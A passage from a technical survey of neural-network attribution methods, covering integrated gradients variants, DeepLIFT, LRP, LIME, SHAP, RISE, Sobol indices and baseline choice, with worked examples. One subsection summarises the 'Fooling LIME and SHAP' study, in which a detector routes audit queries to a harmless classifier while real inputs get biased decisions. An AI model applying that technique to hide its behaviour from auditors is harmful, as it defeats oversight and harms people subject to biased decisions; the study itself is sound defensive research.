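Explaining the probability rather than the logit can also reduce the effect, because the softmax's factor of p(1 − p) shrinks the late gradients as the probability p approaches 1. This doesn't help if the probability levels off at a middling value.

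### Guided integrated gradients

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, change the path instead of cutting it short. They observed that the full gradient can be ten or more times as large as the slope along the path, so most of it points perpendicular to the path. Gradients at different stages tend to be correlated, so the perpendicular parts don't cancel as they might if their directions were random, and pixels that have nothing to do with the prediction accumulate scores.

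Guided integrated gradients builds its path step by step:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels toward their values in the photograph, and add their derivatives times the distance moved to their scores.
4. Repeat until the whole image matches the photograph.

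The method thus changes pixels with steep derivatives later, when their derivatives may be smaller. This greedy procedure approximates the path with the smallest sum of absolute contributions. It needs about as many gradients as ordinary integrated gradients but can't compute them in parallel for one image, because each step depends on the last. The path may also pass through unusual images, so users can force it to meet the straight line at chosen points, called anchors. More anchors bring the result closer to that of ordinary integrated gradients.

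Kapishnikov and colleagues report that the method outperformed related ones in nearly every experiment, and its maps have visibly less noise away from the object. The scores remain complete, since the proof of completeness works for any path. But the method loses linearity, because its path depends on the model. The function k above is the sum of the running function and x1 − x2. Guided integrated gradients gives the running function (0.5, 0.5), since both features have equal derivatives and move together, and gives x1 − x2 the scores (1, −1). Linearity would require (1.5, −0.5) for k. But in k, x2 moves first because its derivative is zero, then x1 moves, and the scores are (1, 0).

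x2 again gets no score for holding the output down. A path chosen to keep contributions small will tend to hide effects that cancel, whether they are noise or real. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues more broadly that gradient-based methods fail to capture conflicts between features accurately.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds. DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the input, records how much each unit's activation differs between the two, and passes shares of the output difference backward through the network.

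The shares travel by means of multipliers. A multiplier is a unit's contribution to the output difference divided by the change in that unit, so it plays the role of a derivative for a change of finite size. In a linear layer, the multiplier is just the weight. At a nonlinearity with one input, the rescale rule sets it to

multiplier = (change in the nonlinearity's output) / (change in its input)

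To get from a feature to the output, one multiplies the multipliers along each route and adds up the routes, exactly as backpropagation does with derivatives. The running function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) has these values:

| Quantity | At the baseline (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Output of the ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output of the network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

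The multiplier at the ReLU is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, although the ReLU's derivative at the input is 0. Each feature enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, so the multiplier from each feature to the output is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each feature changed by 1, so each scores 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

DeepLIFT also avoids the jump in gradient times input for ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.1, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1, the whole output, because constant terms don't change between the baseline and the input and so receive no share.

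The saving in computation comes at the expense of implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of two networks that compute the same function:

- p(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- q(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, both outputs are 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for p but (2, −1) for q, because in p a multiplier of 0.5 applies at the last ReLU and affects both features, while in q a multiplier of 2/3 applies only to x1. Both DeepLIFT results sum to 1, as completeness requires, so checking the total would not reveal a problem.

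Ancona and colleagues relate DeepLIFT's rescale rule to integrated gradients. The rescale multiplier is the average slope of one nonlinearity between its baseline input and its actual input. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point of the path and then averages the products. The two methods generally give different results, but in their tests on simple networks the results were very similar.

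The approximation fails when the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. LSTM networks, an older design for text, do this with gates that scale other signals up or down. On such networks, DeepLIFT with the rescale rule loses completeness, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using it.

The rescale rule can also miss a relevant feature in an ordinary ReLU network. For min(x1, x2), it gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduces a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately at each nonlinearity. RevealCancel averages the effect of adding the positive contributions before and after the negative ones, and for min(x1, x2) it gives each input half of the output.

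### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than DeepLIFT and passes back shares of the output itself, called relevance. The explained logit starts with relevance equal to its value, and every other logit starts with zero. If unit i sends the amount zij = wij · hi to unit j in the next layer, where hi is its activation and wij is the weight, the basic rule is

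Ri = Σj zij / (Σk zkj + bj) · Rj

Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what it received from each, with a share going to its constant term bj. The ε-LRP version adds a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

For the running function at (1, 1), the output is 1 minus a ReLU whose value is 0. The constant 1 accounts for the entire output, so it receives all the relevance, and the features' scores are (0, 0).

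This result equals gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues prove why. They rewrite the methods as backpropagation in which another slope replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity φ. Here z is the input to φ, and z′ is that input when the network receives the baseline. The methods then multiply the resulting product of weights and slopes by xi, or by xi − x′i for DeepLIFT.

| Method | Slope used at φ | Slope in the running function at (1, 1) | Scores |
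|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| ε-LRP | φ(z) / z | 0 | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z and the derivative are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If every nonlinearity is a ReLU, ε-LRP is therefore equivalent to gradient times input and has the same problems with saturation. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion through a different derivation.

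ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no constant terms and every nonlinearity satisfies φ(0) = 0, since every z′ is then zero. In a ReLU network without constant terms, both conditions hold and all the methods in the table agree. Integrated gradients agrees as well, because the gradient of such a network stays the same along the line from zero to the input. The running function has constant terms, which is why its scores differ. For a linear model all the methods coincide regardless.

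Whether LRP violates implementation invariance depends on how it treats constant terms. Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP as violating this property, but a version equivalent to gradient times input can't violate it. If constant terms take no share of the output, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for network p above and (2, −1) for network q. If they do take a share, both networks get (3, −1), and the constant takes the remaining −1.

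ε-LRP can fail badly with other nonlinearities. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01, where the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores then concentrate on a few features and stop being meaningful.

### Rules that ignore later layers

Many users of LRP prefer rules that favour positive contributions, because the maps look cleaner. The simplest is the z⁺ rule, which drops negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that its maps barely depend on the later layers of the network, including the layer that decides between the classes.

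Under the z⁺ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices tends to produce a matrix whose columns are all proportional to one another, so the result has the same pattern whatever relevance we start with.

Suppose that every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, then after five layers the two bottom units hold 57.2% and 42.8% of it. If it all starts at the second unit, they hold 57.0% and 43.0%, so the explanation is almost the same for either class.

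Sixt and colleagues checked this on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 photographs. They replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random numbers and compared the resulting patterns at the bottom. For almost all the modified rules, two unrelated starting points produced patterns with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture were practically identical.

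The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not converge in this way. The basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks and keeps its negative entries. DeepLIFT lets negative weights turn positive contributions into negative ones and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence.

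A common remedy is to use the basic rule in the final dense layers and a positive-leaning rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, the later layers then affect the maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker, while the fine detail stays the same. Sixt and colleagues say such maps may still be useful where local texture is enough for the prediction, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. But the maps can't show why a network chose one class over another.

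*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information used in the decision and shouldn't be read as scores of the inputs. This could explain why they outline objects clearly, but if so, the maps don't divide the output among the features as LRP was supposed to.

### AttnLRP

Transformers add a difficulty because attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An attention layer gives each token a weighted sum of vectors computed from the other tokens, and the network computes the weights from the tokens too. For the product a · v of a weight a and a value vector v, multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to that factor gives a · v for the weight and the same for the value. The scores add up to twice the output, and the excess can grow from layer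 to layer.

AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers. When the model multiplies two activations, AttnLRP gives each factor half of the product's relevance. It replaces the softmax that produces the attention weights with its tangent at the current values. The tangent's constant term takes a share of the relevance, as a bias does in a linear layer. The calculation still takes about one backward pass.

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) chose AttnLRP to trace the internal vectors of vision transformers back to the image, citing how faithful its scores are for individual tokens. When they needed a single number per token, they took the length of that token's vector of scores, which discards the signs and so the distinction between evidence for and against.

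In the same work, Kim and colleagues also measured how concepts in one layer influence concepts in a later one. They tested several methods by adding and removing concepts in order of score, and found integrated gradients the most faithful. This task involves far fewer features than a photograph has pixels, so the result may not carry over to heat maps.

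## Removing features and watching the output

The methods in this section remove part of the input, run the model again and measure how the output changes. Almost all of them need only the model's outputs, whereas gradients and relevance scores require access to a network's weights and inner layers. Many users don't have that access because the model runs on someone else's server, and some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradients.

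### Three choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices:

1. How to remove a feature, for example by painting pixels grey or by substituting a value from another example.
2. Which quantity to watch, such as a logit, a probability, or the loss (which compares the output with the correct answer).
3. How to turn the results into one score per feature.

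The first two choices define a function u(S), the value of the chosen quantity when the model keeps only the features in the set S. With d features there are 2^d such sets, about a million for 20 features and 10^15 for 50. The third choice reduces these values to d scores and causes most of the disagreement between the methods below. The replacement for a removed feature acts as the baseline.

For the running example f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), we remove a feature by setting it to 0. Then u is 0 if we keep neither feature and 1 if we keep at least one.

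### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the output:

ai = u(all features) − u(all features except i)

Removing each of d features in turn takes d + 1 runs of the model, including one on the original input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies the idea to photographs by sliding a grey square over the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in one inner layer responded to the lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel.

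The map depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels, and considered 35 × 35 a good trade-off between a sharp map and a smooth one.

For the running function, occlusion gives each feature a score of 0, as the gradient did, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Covert and colleagues warn that groups of correlated features can all score near zero this way, even if they are important together. In the bicycle example, covering either wheel alone would leave the logit unchanged. A square large enough to cover both wheels would lower the logit, but would also hide the frame.

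The opposite procedure starts with nothing and adds one feature, which gives each feature in the running function a score of 1.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes several features at once and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and grey out a random selection of them in each copy. For text, they delete words. A mask z records which features a copy keeps, with zi = 1 for a kept feature and zi = 0 for a removed one. LIME then chooses the coefficients b that minimise

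Σz π(z) · (u(z) − b0 − Σi bi · zi)², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the masked copy and the original, so copies that resemble the original get more weight. The coefficient bi is the score of feature i. To keep the explanation short, LIME usually allows only a few nonzero coefficients, such as those for 10 superpixels.

Ribeiro and colleagues took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 masked copies of the input. Explaining one prediction by the Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

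The kernel width σ can greatly affect the scores. If we fit the running function to all four masks, with D² equal to the number of removed features, each feature scores 1/(1 + exp(1/σ²)), which is 0.02 for σ = 0.5, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 2. A narrow kernel mostly counts copies with one feature missing, where the output doesn't change, so the scores approach those from occlusion. A wide kernel gives more weight to the copy with both features missing. The scores also lack completeness. At σ = 1, they add up to 0.54, and the linear model predicts an output of 1.07 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1.

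LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would help little elsewhere.

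The explanation can only use features the user has defined. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behavior that no combination of present and absent superpixels can explain. A linear model may also fit badly if the output changes in a complicated way, but users can measure the error and report it with the scores.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

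Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Suppose we add the features one by one in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives:

ai = ΣS [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (u(S with i) − u(S)), summed over all sets S that don't contain i

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i. For the running function, the formula gives (0.5, 0.5), the same result as averaging over the two orders.

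Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use Shapley values for their method SHAP. They show that no other way of assigning additive scores has all of these properties:

- The scores satisfy completeness, which they call local accuracy.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of 0.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score doesn't go down.

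The proof takes u as given, so we still have to choose how to remove a feature. SHAP defines u(S) as the model's average output over the data when the features in S have their actual values. For a linear model with independent features, each score is then the weight times the feature's distance from its average. In the investment model, someone with the average amount in x2 would get a score of 0 for it, even if emptying that account would remove most of their predicted capital.

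The exact formula needs u for every set. KernelSHAP gets the same values from LIME's regression by using a different weight,

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where k is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, so the fit has to match the output exactly with no features and with all of them. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these conditions as constraints. For the running function, they require b0 = 0 and b1 + b2 = 1, and the best fit to the remaining two masks is again (0.5, 0.5).

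With 10 features, a mask that keeps either one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weight declines steadily as the mask removes more features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this difference substantially changes how the two methods divide nonlinear effects between features.

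Covert and colleagues show that the same regression produces several other scores. Using only the full input and the copies with one feature missing gives the occlusion scores. Weighting every mask equally gives Banzhaf values, which game theorists developed to measure voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all sets of the other features, with each set weighted equally. These values usually lack completeness. For example, if any one of three features is enough for an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

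### RISE

RISE scores a feature by the average output over the random masks that keep it:

ai = average of u(S) over the sampled sets S that contain i

*RISE* (2018) removes each image region with a probability of 0.5 by setting it to zero, and uses the same n runs for all the regions. The paper reports that RISE outperformed existing methods on automatic tests that measure how the output changes, and was competitive on a test based on where people locate the object. Its advantage on the automatic tests may come partly from its similarity to them, since both depend on the output for altered images.

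For the running function, both features score 1 because keeping either guarantees an output of 1. A third feature that the function ignored would still score 0.75, the average output over all masks. RISE scores are therefore useful for comparing regions, but a positive score doesn't show that a region contributed. Subtracting the average output over masks that remove the feature corrects this and gives the Banzhaf value, which is 0.5 for x1 and x2 and 0 for the unused feature.

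### Sobol indices and HSIC

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each feature's presence or absence. The first-order index is

Si = Var(average output given zi) / Var(output)

In the running example, the four equally likely masks give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which have a variance of 0.1875. The average output is 1 with x1 present and 0.5 with it absent, and these averages have a variance of 0.0625. The first-order index of x1 is the second variance divided by the first, or 1/3, and x2 has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two features. A feature's total index also includes every interaction that involves it, so it is 2/3 for each feature.

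A standard way to estimate both kinds of index starts with two sets of n random masks. For each of the d features, it builds another n masks by copying that feature's column from one set into the other. The model therefore runs n(d + 2) times, or 1,632 times for 49 image regions and n = 32. Sobol indices have no sign, so a feature that lowers the output can score as high as one that raises it. The same calculation works for concepts if the masks act on concept coefficients. Fel and colleagues note that CRAFT, a concept-extraction method, uses it to rank the concepts for a class.

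HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the statistical dependence between a feature's mask and the output. It compares every pair of runs and gives a high score if runs that treated the feature alike also tended to have similar outputs. With n runs, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ trace(K · H · L · H) / (n − 1)²

K contains the similarities between the runs' mask values for the feature, L contains the similarities between their outputs, and H subtracts the averages. If the similarity of two numbers is their product, HSIC is the squared covariance of the mask and the output, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for each feature of the running function. Other similarity measures can also detect dependence that leaves the average output unchanged.

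HSIC needs only n runs because every feature can use the same masks. But it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features, x1 and x2, is present. With random masks, the output is 1 half the time whether x1 is present or not, so the HSIC score and first-order Sobol index of x1 are both 0, although its total Sobol index is 1.

### Learned masks

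Another approach is to search for a small set of features whose removal lowers the output. Fong and Vedaldi did this for images in 2017 with a method called Meaningful Perturbations. Covert and colleagues write its goal as finding the set S that minimises

u(all features except S) + λ · |S|

where λ is the penalty for each removed feature. Trying every set would take too many runs, so the method lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 and adjusts it step by step. It uses gradients for this, so each step takes a forward and a backward pass and the user needs access to the network. The resulting mask shows which region to remove, and doesn't divide the output among the features.

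In the running example, removing nothing gives a total of 1, removing one feature gives 1 + λ and removing both gives 2λ. The best mask therefore removes both features if λ is below 0.5 and neither if λ is above 0.5. With λ below 0.5, this search can find the redundant pair that occlusion misses.

Some methods instead search for a small set of features that keeps the output high. With a limit of one feature, x1 and x2 are equally good answers, and the search picks one arbitrarily. A reader could easily conclude that the other doesn't matter.

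Meaningful Perturbations removes regions by blurring them. Covert and colleagues point out that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain recognisable when blurred, so the model may still use information the method is meant to remove.

### Redundant and complementary features

The function min(x1, x2) helps show what the scores leave out. Like the running function, it outputs 1 at (1, 1), but removing either feature lowers its output to 0. On inputs of 0 and 1, it is the logical "and", while the running function is the logical "or".

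| Method | What the score measures | Model runs | Scores for "or" | Scores for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop when one feature is missing | d + 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, σ = 1 | Coefficient in a weighted linear fit | n | (0.27, 0.27) | (0.73, 0.73) |
| Shapley values | Average change over all orders | 2^d if exact | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| RISE | Average output with the feature present | n | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
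| Sobol, first-order | Share of the output's variance | n(d + 2) | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| HSIC, product similarity | Dependence between mask and output | n | (0.016, 0.016) | (0.016, 0.016) |

Shapley values solve the redundancy problem in that neither feature gets a zero. But they are identical for the two functions, so a user can't learn from them whether losing one feature would matter. Occlusion shows this correctly in both cases, even though its scores add up to 0 for one function and 2 for the other.

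An interaction score can supply the missing information:

I = u(both) − u(only x1) − u(only x2) + u(neither)

This difference is −1 for "or", where the features are redundant, and +1 for "and", where neither feature has an effect without the other. With more features, one can average the difference over sets of the remaining ones. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and an input with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs.

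### Sampling noise and large models

Most users can't run the model on every set of features, so they take a random sample. The scores then change from one run of the method to the next, and features with similar scores can easily swap places in the ranking. In the running example, a random order gives x1 a contribution of either 1 or 0. Averaging over 100 orders leaves a standard error of 0.05 around the true value of 0.5, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders.

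LIME's scores can also vary with the random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise because the fit gives more weight to copies close to the original, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should take into account. I find Ribeiro and colleagues' argument weak, because if a few nearby copies have most of the weight, the fit effectively depends on a smaller sample. Repeating the procedure with different random masks is a simple way to see which scores are stable.

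KernelSHAP makes better use of each model run than averaging over feature orders does. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) explains that every set of features it evaluates helps to estimate all the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* found KernelSHAP's regression much more accurate than averaging on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100.

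*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that improves the sampling further. The package always includes the empty and full sets and draws the others in proportion to their KernelSHAP weights. It can then correct each weight for the probability that the set would appear in the sample at all, so a set doesn't gain influence because it happened to be drawn several times. It also solves the regression for many predictions together, although the model still has to run on the masked copies of each input.

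Even with these improvements, scoring a large language model's prediction takes many runs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 1,001 runs for occlusion alone. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpreting language models, calls SHAP "extremely slow" and suggests adding up scores by sentence or scoring only the content words. Removing whole sentences would also reduce the number of features. Ten sentences form only 1,024 possible sets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values and every pairwise interaction, but the scores no longer show which words mattered.

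Bau Lab also advises caution with LIME and SHAP on transformers because transformers can't represent additive models, in which each feature contributes separately. This is a good reason to check how well a linear fit matches the model, but it doesn't invalidate Shapley values, which exist for any function u, including non-additive ones like the running example.

A user who needs many explanations can train a second network to produce each one in a single forward pass. Covert and colleagues describe several such methods. The drawbacks are the extra training and the errors that the second network can introduce.

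### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing features creates inputs that may be unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with grey holes or a sentence without its verb. With tabular data, KernelSHAP may keep a loan applicant's age of 20 but take the length of employment from another applicant, which can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that KernelSHAP's default way of filling in values assumes that features are independent.

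Training does little to constrain what a model does with such inputs. A drop in the output could mean that the removed feature supported the prediction, or only that the model handles the altered input badly. All the scores above depend on these outputs. Completeness doesn't solve the problem, because the scores can add up correctly even if the values of u in between are meaningless.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

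Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this weakness. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator examine it with LIME or SHAP. The company wraps the classifier in a program with three parts:

- a detector that decides whether an input looks real or altered
- the biased classifier, which handles the real inputs
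- a harmless classifier, which handles the altered ones

LIME and SHAP mostly query altered inputs, so their scores describe the harmless classifier. Real people still get the biased decisions.

To build the detector, Slack and colleagues altered the training examples the way LIME or SHAP does and trained a random forest to tell the altered examples from the originals. They tested the attack on data about 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless ones used a single feature, which in the first two datasets was artificial and unrelated to race.

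| Dataset | LIME: sensitive feature lost first place | SHAP: sensitive feature lost first place | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME attack, the wrapped classifier made the same decision as the biased one for every real input in the test data. For one defendant, the LIME coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for the artificial feature went from 0 to 0.42. The SHAP attack was less precise (last column) because the detector mistook some real inputs for altered ones. It was also less effective when the harmless classifier used two features, and removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the scores over several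 features.

Changing LIME's kernel width didn't stop the attack, but classifiers designed to fool LIME failed against SHAP. The attack on LIME also needed an accurate detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above about 0.8. Masked copies that look more like real data should therefore make the attack harder. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against the attack.

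A regulator with real cases could have caught these classifiers without any attribution method. The biased COMPAS classifier gave one answer for every African-American defendant and the other for everyone else, so comparing its decisions by race would have revealed the rule. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find this way, especially if race were correlated with legitimate reasons for a decision.

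## Choosing the baseline that stands for absence

Integrated gradients and the removal-based methods both need a baseline to represent a feature's absence. The running example, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), shows how much the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
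| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1/6, 1/3) | (1/4, 1/4) | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

From the baseline (0.5, 0), the sum of the features grows from 0.5 to 2 and reaches the ceiling a third of the way along the path. Both derivatives therefore average 1/3. Since x1 moves by only 0.5 and x2 by 1, their scores are 1/6 and 1/3. The Shapley values are equal because restoring either feature first raises the output from 0.5 to 1. From the baseline (1, 0), the output is already 1, so there is no change to divide between the features.

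Every row satisfies completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose a baseline. The first row compares the input with having nothing, and the second compares it with a situation where x1 was already 0.5. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but a user who wants one comparison and gets the other will be misled.

### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the natural baseline for photographs. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that integrated gradients then always gives black pixels a score of zero, because they don't differ from the baseline. In a picture of a killer whale, the black parts of the whale scored zero. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

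The problem also occurs outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is all zeros, a blood sugar of 0 would get a score of 0, even though it would be fatal.

They discuss several replacements for the black image, each with its own assumption about what a missing pixel looks like.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
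|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel to the end of the valid range farthest from its value | The result is roughly a negative of the photograph and still shows what was in it |
| Blur | Smooth the photograph | Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so edges and fine texture tend to get more of the credit |
| Uniform noise | Give every pixel a random value | Some values land close to the original by chance, and those pixels score near zero |
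| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the photograph | As above, and weak noise leaves the photograph recognisable |
| Average over several | Draw many baselines and average the scores | The user has to choose where to draw them from |

Experiments can't easily settle the choice of baseline, because a test that removes pixels must replace them with something, and it may favour a baseline that uses the same replacement. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels and tracked the logit. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others, but the blur baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

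*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) reports a larger comparison on 2,500 photographs. Its measure is the area between two curves of the model's output, one as pixels are added in order of score and one as they are removed, so higher is better.

| Baseline for integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.371 | 0.504 | 0.253 |
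| Gaussian noise | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.161 |
| Average pixel value of the photograph | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.339 |

Switching from black to the average pixel value improved the result by 9 to 34%, and switching to noise worsened it by 18 to 36%. That ordering may not hold for other networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports testing twelve baselines with a variant of integrated gradients. On the EVA-02 image model, five single-colour baselines had almost identical deletion scores, between 0.537 and 0.538. A baseline made by permuting windows of the image had the worst deletion score of the twelve (0.659) but the best score on another measure. The paper concludes that the baseline's effect on the stability of the scores depends on the network and follows no general pattern.

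### Baselines with the same output

Akhtar and Jalwana's own baseline is even further from the usual idea of absence. They start from a blurred photograph and adjust it in small steps until the network's logits nearly match those of the original, while keeping every pixel at least a minimum distance from its original value. With three such baselines per image, their method scored 0.531, 0.623 and 0.402 on the three networks. The method also discards some gradients along the path, but most of the gain comes from the baseline. When they put the ordinary baseline back, the ResNet-50 score fell to 0.381.

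They want equal logits because a ReLU network is linear only within small regions, each with different weights, and a path from a distant baseline crosses many of them. In their two-feature example, x1 has four times the weight of x2 near the input, but this ratio is reversed near zero. Integrated gradients can then give x2 the larger score, which they call counter-intuitive. A baseline in the same region as the input avoids this.

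The result is only counter-intuitive if the score is meant to describe the weights that apply at the input. If the score is meant to explain how the output rose from its value at zero, x2 should get a larger score, because it produced most of the early rise. Their remedy also has a drawback. If the baseline and the input have the same logits, completeness requires the scores to add up to about zero. For the running function, (0.8, 0.8) would qualify as a baseline, and both features would score 0, just as they do with the plain gradient. The test results are good evidence that the method ranks pixels well, but its scores no longer explain where the output came from.

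### Shifting the inputs

A baseline can also change its meaning without anyone noticing. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, discussed earlier for its two digit classifiers, contains a simple way to make this happen. Suppose we add a constant vector m to every input. A unit in the first layer used to compute w · x + b. If we also replace its constant term b with b − w · m, the unit computes

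w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

Every activation in the network is the same as before, and so is every prediction.

Subtracting 1 from both features changes the running function to 1 − ReLU(−1 − x1 − x2) and the input to (0, 0). The output is still 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients now gives (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5), because the input equals the baseline.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues did the same to a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs. The maps changed for gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. Integrated gradients maps also stayed the same when the baseline was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, because that value moves with the data.

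This baseline also failed under a less regular shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image, an image filled with the smallest value no longer corresponded to black, and the checks showed up in the heat map. They also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat, designed to make gradient times input produce a map of their choice for one particular digit.

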